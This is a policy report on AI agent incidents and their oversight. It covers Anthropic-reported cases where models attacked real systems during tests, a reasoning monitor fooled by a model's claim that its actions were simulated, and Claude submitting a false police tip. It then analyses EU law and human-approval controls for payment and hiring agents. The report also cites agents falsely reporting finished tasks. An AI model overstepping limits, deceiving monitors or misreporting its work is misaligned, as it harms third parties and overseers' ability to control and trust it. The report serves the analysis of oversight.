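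The companies were instead relying on the model to recognise a real target and stop. Anthropic's July report described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. Its September follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, revised that view, finding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to risk harm to complete their task. The revision is convincing because it rests on experiments as well as the models' own explanations.

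Anthropic restarted the internal research model from different points in its run. The model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped in the original run by chance. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, which is a large improvement but still too high a failure rate for a control.

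### Monitoring and the review of logs

Anthropic had detailed records of every run, including the models' written reasoning, but nobody had read the relevant ones. Anthropic said real-time monitoring would have revealed the problem sooner. The two affected organisations that it managed to contact in July hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

Anthropic took about seven months to find the January case. Its first search, which relied on an AI agent to select transcripts, missed a group of runs with internet access. Staff found those runs only while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluation group that Anthropic had asked to investigate. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four cases and nothing similar or worse.

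The first stage used a fairly simple test and reduced the work by 98%, which suggests that a company could run it every night. An alert after the first day would not have undone an intrusion, but it could have prevented later ones. Four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company.

Anthropic also checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the three main cases. The live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this behaviour. The AI check in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three. A third kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. This is a good reason for a check to get its facts from a source other than the agent.

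### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

The clearest case for prior checks comes from incidents other than the four cybersecurity cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes Claude submitting sensitive forms on real websites, exploiting a basic software flaw, and working around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Anthropic considers these incidents much less severe than the cybersecurity cases.

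In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form as though it were a witness, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of a suspect, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out.

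| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip, and the police email system marks the notification as spam |
| Late July | Anthropic begins reviewing old tests, starting with cybersecurity |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds the tip in its logs and ends the test |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police |
| 8 October | After a meeting with Anthropic, officers find the tip in their records |
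| 9 October | Anthropic and the police publish their accounts |

Anthropic had told the model not to log in, open accounts, give personal details, buy anything or submit "anything destructive". These instructions did not prohibit submitting forms, and they left the model to decide what was destructive. An automatic limit could have blocked every form submission, whether or not it was destructive. It would also have blocked some harmless searches, but that matters little in a test.

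According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. This doesn't explain the Philadelphia case well, because Claude had no restriction to work around. In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the last step. Claude submitted some of them because it expected another confirmation page. Better training may reduce such mistakes, but the safeguard still depended on how a third party had designed its website.

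#### Why it took 81 days

Finding the tip took 72 days, mainly because Anthropic first reviewed the tests it considered riskiest and reached this one last. The police were unlikely to notice the tip themselves because the name and contact fields were blank and the notification was in the spam folder, where nobody read it.

Anthropic then took another nine days to tell the police. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic said it notified them as soon as its technical review was complete. But it had known enough on 28 September to end the test, and it could have warned them that day not to act on the tip, then explained the mistake once the review was done. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and that criticism is hard to answer for the nine days Anthropic took to report it.

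The police's own spam filter kept the tip from reaching detectives. The police also vet tips before passing them on, so a person might have caught it if the filter had not.

#### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic added a validation step for future tests and said it would change its training. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". Southern (2026) also reports the suspension in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

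This is the right default. Tests on copied websites are safer but less realistic, and a model may behave differently if it thinks nothing is real. When Anthropic restores access, it could let agents read live pages but hold anything they try to send.

### Which EU law applies

The part of the AI Act relevant to these tests is its chapter on general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies can build into their products. Article 14 doesn't cover the tests, because its design requirements apply to high-risk systems and none of the models was being tested as one.

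The strictest duties in that chapter apply to models with "systemic risk", a category the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, their providers must:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks from the model's development;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
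- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Nothing here requires a check before each tool call. A regulator could argue that a sealed test environment or a list of permitted addresses is necessary to mitigate risk, but the provider initially decides which measures to use.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories commit to managing risk throughout a model's life and reporting serious incidents by set deadlines. A provider must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. If that deadline applied to the three cases Anthropic found on 24 July, the company's report was due on 29 July, the day before it disclosed them to the public.

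The Philadelphia tip would probably not count as a serious incident, because nobody acted on it and the Act's definition covers outcomes such as death, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights law. If it did count, Article 55 would require a report to the AI Office, but not to the police department that received the false evidence.

### Is testing exempt?

The Act may not apply to some of these tests, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on AI models before they go on the market. Some lawyers make this argument, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

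The wording gives them a good case for unreleased models. It also makes practical sense, because a developer has to be able to study a dangerous ability before knowing how to control it.

The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data and check conformity. An exercise that accidentally reaches a stranger's computer over the internet involves a real system, but it doesn't fit that definition well.

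The duty to address risks from development is a stronger argument against the exemption, because the duty would have much less effect if everything before release were exempt. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models also treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. But the guidelines aren't binding, and a defender of the exemption could answer that the duty begins at release and only then covers how the provider developed the model.

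The exemption is weakest in the Philadelphia case, because Haiku 4.5 was already on sale, and strongest for a research model that never leaves the company, even though such a model broke into a real business. On this reading, the Act applies more easily to the less serious incident than to the more serious one. Even if a test is exempt from the Act, other laws, such as those on computer crime and personal data, can still apply to it.

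### The Commission's inquiries

By mid-October, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the EU market and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. All the incidents described in detail here began before that date, so the companies may dispute whether the Commission can fine them for earlier conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case over any failure that continued into August, such as poor monitoring or a late report.

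The Commission will first have to decide whether the research exemption applies. If it rules that the exemption doesn't apply, the companies can challenge the decision before the EU's Court of Justice, which could take years. The Commission's questions may have an effect sooner, because a company that has to explain how it contains its agents has a reason to test that containment before it answers.

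## Where the requirements overlap: a payment and a job rejection under each rule

Many companies will run agents for both accounts and recruitment, and different rules apply to each. Suppose a company's accounts agent proposes to pay €48,000 to a supplier whose bank details changed the day before, and its recruitment agent proposes to reject an applicant for a sales job. Either proposal could be a mistake, because a fraudster may have sent the new bank details in the supplier's name, and the recruitment agent may have misread the applicant's CV.

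### What triggers each law

Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine categories by the work they do and list the EU laws that each category triggers. For recruitment agents, these include the AI Act's high-risk rules and Article 22 of the GDPR. For finance agents, they list the GDPR, because invoices contain details of staff and suppliers, and the high-risk rules only if the agent assesses creditworthiness. They leave payment law off the finance list, although it matters most for the €48,000 payment, but mention elsewhere that connecting an agent to a payment gateway brings in the EU's payment directive.

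The categories are too broad to determine which rules a particular agent triggers, so Nannini and colleagues also recommend asking whether each of its tools processes personal data, connects to a product that generates data (such as a smart meter), publishes or moderates content on a platform, or operates in a regulated sector. The accounts agent's invoice reader triggers the GDPR, and its payment tool triggers payment law. The recruitment agent's CV reader and email tool both process personal data. Their method covers the high-risk list in a separate step.

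Paying a supplier is normally outside that list, but an accounts agent can become high-risk through its other work. The European Commission's draft examples of high-risk systems include a tool that ranks self-employed service providers, and *Employment Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes that the employment category covers freelancers. Paying a freelance translator's invoice isn't recruitment, but if the agent also ranks translators to decide who gets the next job, it is probably high-risk.

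Article 4 of the AI Act still applies to a company that uses the accounts agent. Since the European Union amended the Act in July 2026, the article has required companies to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but not to guarantee any particular level. The clerk who watches the agent should therefore get some training. The amendments also added "Agentic AI" to a list of technology codes for certification bodies, but the code doesn't change which duties apply to an agent.

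Nannini and colleagues also list the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026. It wouldn't help with either the payment or the job rejection, because it doesn't compensate for purely financial loss or for discrimination alone. Their example of a client who loses money on an agent's investment advice seems to fall outside it for the same reason.

### The payment

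If a clerk authenticates the payment, dynamic linking ensures only that the €48,000 goes to the account on her screen, even if a fraudster owns it. The bank's check that the payee's name matches the account number is more useful here, but the company may have opted out of it for batches of payments.

A pending regulation would extend this check to every transfer. The Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) reports that a European Parliament committee approved the rules on 1 December and that the final vote is due on 14 December. The regulation would also make banks refund customers deceived by a fraudster posing as their bank, but this rule wouldn't cover a fraudster posing as a supplier.

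The company probably can't get its money back under the existing refund rule either. *Payment services* (2026), a Court of Justice press release on a Polish phishing case, explains that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, even if it thinks the customer was grossly negligent. The bank can then try to recover the money from the customer, but it has to prove the negligence. The victim in that case lost about €700 because a stranger used her login details. Here, the clerk would have authorised the payment herself. If the agent had sent it through a channel the company set up for that purpose, the bank could argue that the company had consented.

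Voluntary texts come closer to preventing the fraud. Singapore's framework includes payments among the actions that may need human approval, and a company that uses NIST's security catalogue can require two people to approve this payment. But they may both accept the forged letter. To check whether the letter is genuine, the company could call the supplier on a number it had before the change. None of the binding rules discussed here requires this.

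### The rejection

The recruitment agent is high-risk because it evaluates applicants. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a ranking tool that recruiters are free to override and a background check that is formally subject to human review but heavily influences which applicants advance. Tools that schedule interviews or acknowledge applications are exempt. By the same reasoning, software that only sends rejections a recruiter has already decided on would probably be exempt, but this agent proposes the rejection.

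From December 2027, a recruiter must be able to override a rejection by a new AI agent, but the agent can still send the rejection before she sees it unless the provider's risk assessment shows that it has to wait.

The GDPR already applies. An approval gate with real review is the simplest way to comply with Article 22, but an employer that qualifies for an exception can let the agent decide alone.

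Spain's data protection authority has stricter advice in its 71 pages of guidance on agents, published in February 2026. Nannini and colleagues report that it adopts a "rule of 2", under which an agent should not have all of the following without human oversight:

- input from untrusted sources;
- access to sensitive data;
- the power to take actions that affect individuals.

The rule allows an agent to have any two of the three properties. The recruitment agent has all three, because anyone can send it a CV, it holds applicants' personal data, and it can reject them. The accounts agent clearly has the first two, but a payment to a company may not count as affecting an individual. So the rule is a good quick test for the job rejection, but it could miss a €48,000 payment fraud.

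### The five questions, answered

The table shows which action each text covers and the answers to the five questions, assuming each law applies to the company. It leaves out the rules for brokers and the Financial Stability Board's practices because both are for financial firms. It also leaves out China's guidelines because they don't assign particular actions to their three kinds of decision. The draft European standards would add detail to the AI Act's row but have no legal force yet.

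| Text | Action covered | Who must act? | When? | By what mechanism? | With what proof? | Under what sanction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU payment law | Payment | The bank | Before it carries out the payment | Customer authentication tied to amount and payee, unless exempt | The bank's record of authentication | Refund of unauthorised payments; national penalties |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Rejection, from December 2027 | Provider and employer | Before sale and during use | Power to override, reverse or stop | Automatic logs, normally kept at least six months | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
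| GDPR, Article 22 | Rejection, if solely automated | Employer | Exception needed first; human intervention afterwards | Prohibition with exceptions | Employer must be able to show compliance | Up to €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Rejection, without meaningful human involvement | Employer | Mainly after the decision | Right to contest it and obtain human intervention | Employer must be able to show compliance | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover |
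| California, from January 2027 | Rejection, if software replaces human judgement | Employer | Notice before use; explanation on request | Notice, access and, with exceptions, opt-out | Records of requests and responses | Fines for each violation |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Rejection, if the output materially influences it | Mainly the employer | Notice of use; explanation within 30 days of rejection | Human review afterwards, where commercially reasonable | Records kept at least three years | Action by the attorney general |
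| South Korea, Article 34 | Rejection | Businesses providing the AI or services that use it | No set moment | Human management and supervision | Records of safety measures | Order to correct, then up to 30 million won |
| AI RMF | Both | The organisation | It decides | Documented oversight; a way to deactivate the system | Its own documents | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Both | The organisation | It decides | Documented processes for responsible use | Event logs and an outside audit | Loss of the certificate |
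| SP 800-53, dual authorisation | Both, if the organisation selects it | The organisation | Before the action | Approval by two people | Audit records, under separate controls | None for a private company, except by contract |
| Singapore's framework | Both | The organisation | Before high-stakes or irreversible actions | Human approval, with refusal if nobody is available | Logs of high-risk activity | None |

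Payment law is the only binding text in the table that normally requires approval of each individual action. It predates today's agents, and its exemption for secure corporate processes covers the channel an accounts agent is likely to use. The voluntary texts at the bottom of the table include stricter checks, but no authority will fine a private company for ignoring them.

The company could therefore let both actions go ahead without anyone seeing them first and stay within EU law. The bank would have to accept the €48,000 payment under the corporate exemption. The employer would need an exception under the GDPR, and the provider's risk assessment would have to allow rejections without prior approval. These conditions are substantial, particularly the GDPR exception, but none requires a person to look at this applicant's CV before she gets the rejection email.

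### What an official crosswalk shows

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists several crosswalks for the AI RMF, including the one for ISO/IEC 42001 and one for AI Verify, an earlier Singapore framework. Another, from January 2023, compares the AI RMF's trustworthiness characteristics with the proposed AI Act, so it is not a guide to the final law.

The ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk matches parts of two texts, but the matched parts can require different evidence. These four rows matter most for the payment and the job rejection.

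| AI RMF outcome | Matching parts of ISO/IEC 42001 | Evidence the match doesn't guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Map 3.5: processes for human oversight | Design and development processes, technical documentation, information for users | That a clerk or recruiter at this company reviews anything |
| Manage 2.4: ability to deactivate a system | Intended use, plus the same three parts | That someone can cancel payments waiting in the queue |
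| Manage 4.1: monitoring, including appeal and override | Internal audit, operation and monitoring, external reporting, customers | That the applicant can get a wrong rejection reversed |
| Measure 2.4: monitoring during use | Monitoring and measurement, operation, event logs | That the log names the person who approved the payment |

Suppose an auditor wants evidence of human oversight for the accounts agent. The supplier's technical documentation and user manual fit the matched parts of ISO/IEC 42001 quite well. Under Map 3.5, the company should also be able to show the auditor its own oversight process and an assessment of it. Neither set of documents proves that anyone checked the new bank details.

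Many of the crosswalk's references are to Annex B of the standard, which is guidance. The crosswalk also has mistakes. For example, NIST correctly gives the title of section B.3.2 as "AI roles and responsibilities" in one row, but gives it as "Management review inputs" in the row on who oversees AI systems.

Similar words can also refer to different things. In a crosswalk for ISO/IEC 42005, a standard on impact assessments, NIST matches the AI RMF's accountability category with sections called "Allocating responsibilities" and "Approval process". The approval in that section is part of the assessment process. If a manager approved an assessment of the accounts agent in March, that would not be evidence that anybody approved a payment in November.

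Nannini and colleagues argue that ISO/IEC 42001 manages risk to the organisation, whereas the European quality management standard, EN 18286, manages risk to people outside it. For the job rejection, the first would address the company's risk of being sued and the second the harm to the applicant. This overstates the difference, since the NIST crosswalk lists several parts of ISO/IEC 42001 on assessing the impact on individuals. Still, a company can assess that impact and then accept it under its own risk criteria, so ISO/IEC 42001 certification doesn't show that applicants are well protected.

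### The common core

Most of the texts written for AI share three duties: make named people responsible, be able to stop the system, and keep records. The AI Act, the AI RMF and Singapore's framework all include them in some form. ISO/IEC 42001 is weaker on stopping the system because it mentions a reviewer's power to override only in guidance. Data protection and payment law rely mostly on rights for the applicant and liability for the bank.

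A company can satisfy this core and still get both actions wrong. The accounts agent may have a responsible manager, a stop button and a complete log, but the €48,000 will still be gone before the manager opens the log. The core helps the company find out what happened and prevent later mistakes, but the company has to hold the payment to prevent this loss.

### Keeping records and deleting them

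The clearest conflict is between keeping logs and minimising personal data. Under the AI Act, the employer must normally keep the recruitment agent's logs for at least six months. Colorado requires records to be kept for three years, and the draft European logging standard could require longer where harm is irreversible. The GDPR, however, requires the employer to hold only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as necessary.

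The AI Act partly settles this. Its six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply if data protection law provides otherwise, and the text that the European Union adopted in July confirms that the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR. The GDPR lets the employer refuse an erasure request if it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. The employer can therefore justify keeping relevant logs for six months fairly easily, but it is harder to justify keeping every CV for three years in case somebody wants to study the agent.

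One solution is to store the record of the decision separately from the material behind it. The permanent log would contain the score, the model version, the reviewer, the reason and a hash of the CV. The CV would be kept in a separate store with a deletion date, and deleting it would leave the chain of hashes intact. For short items such as a name, the employer should add a random value before calculating the hash and later delete that value too. Otherwise, someone could hash likely names until one matched.

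This reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, because once the CV is deleted, nobody can check whether the agent misread its dates. The best time to delete the CV is probably when the applicant can no longer bring a discrimination claim, or when the case ends if she brings one. The decision record may still count as personal data, so it needs a deletion date as well. The payment is easier because accounting law generally requires the company to keep the invoice for years.

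An agent's memory makes deletion harder. The Spanish authority wants companies to separate memory by user and purpose, limit how long they keep it, and make erasure possible. But Nannini and colleagues recommend saving regular snapshots of an agent's memory to detect whether its behaviour has drifted. If the employer erases an applicant's data from the live memory but not from the snapshots, it still holds her data. The employer needs to either index whose data each snapshot contains or delete each snapshot soon after saving it.

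Rules on automated decisions also conflict with advice to save human attention for a few important actions. A UK employer that wants to stay outside those rules has to review every rejection. Reviewing only the doubtful cases would probably make the reviews better, but the remaining rejections would be automated decisions, and the employer would have to provide the legal safeguards for them.

### One set of controls for both agents

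A company that wanted one system for both agents could meet the operational parts of most of these texts with the following controls:

1. Give each agent its own identity, a named owner and only the access it needs.
2. Put an enforcement point outside the model, and have it hold every rejection, every payment to a new or changed account, and every payment above a set amount.
3. Have a competent person check the original evidence. The clerk phones the supplier on the old number. The recruiter reads the CV before seeing the score.
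4. Refuse the action if no reviewer is available.
5. Provide a stop control that cancels waiting actions and lists the ones already completed.
6. Record the exact proposal, what the reviewer saw, the decision and the result, with a deletion date for each kind of data.
7. Give applicants and suppliers a way to reach someone who can correct a mistake.
8. Test reviewers with planted errors.

The record of the result should come from the bank or the mail server. Nannini and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported finishing tasks when the system's state showed they had not.

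A payment to a newly changed account should be held whatever the amount. Nannini and colleagues reject a rule that every financial action needs approval, because it treats routine and risky payments alike. An amount threshold alone isn't much better. Suppose, using invented rates, that one in 20 payments to a newly changed account is fraudulent, but only one in 10,000 to an old account. The expected loss is then €45 on a €900 payment to the changed account, but €4.80 on a €48,000 payment to the old one.

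Nannini and colleagues suggest that an agent should continue with any work that doesn't depend on the held action, so the other suppliers still get paid on time. This works less well in recruitment. If the agent fills the last interview place while the recruiter is reconsidering a rejection, her decision comes too late. The system should keep a place free until she has decided.

These controls would still leave several duties unmet. Only the provider can carry out the AI Act's conformity assessment and prepare the technical documentation for the recruitment agent. The employer must also notify applicants, offer an opt-out in California where no exception applies, and have a legal basis for using applicants' data.

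They would also miss some harms. A recruiter who reads one CV at a time may find each rejection reasonable and never notice that the agent recommends rejecting women more often than equally qualified men. Finding that pattern requires statistics across all the decisions, and possibly sensitive data that the employer would rather not hold. The phone call to check the payment confirms that the bank details are genuine, but the supplier may still have billed €48,000 for goods it never delivered.
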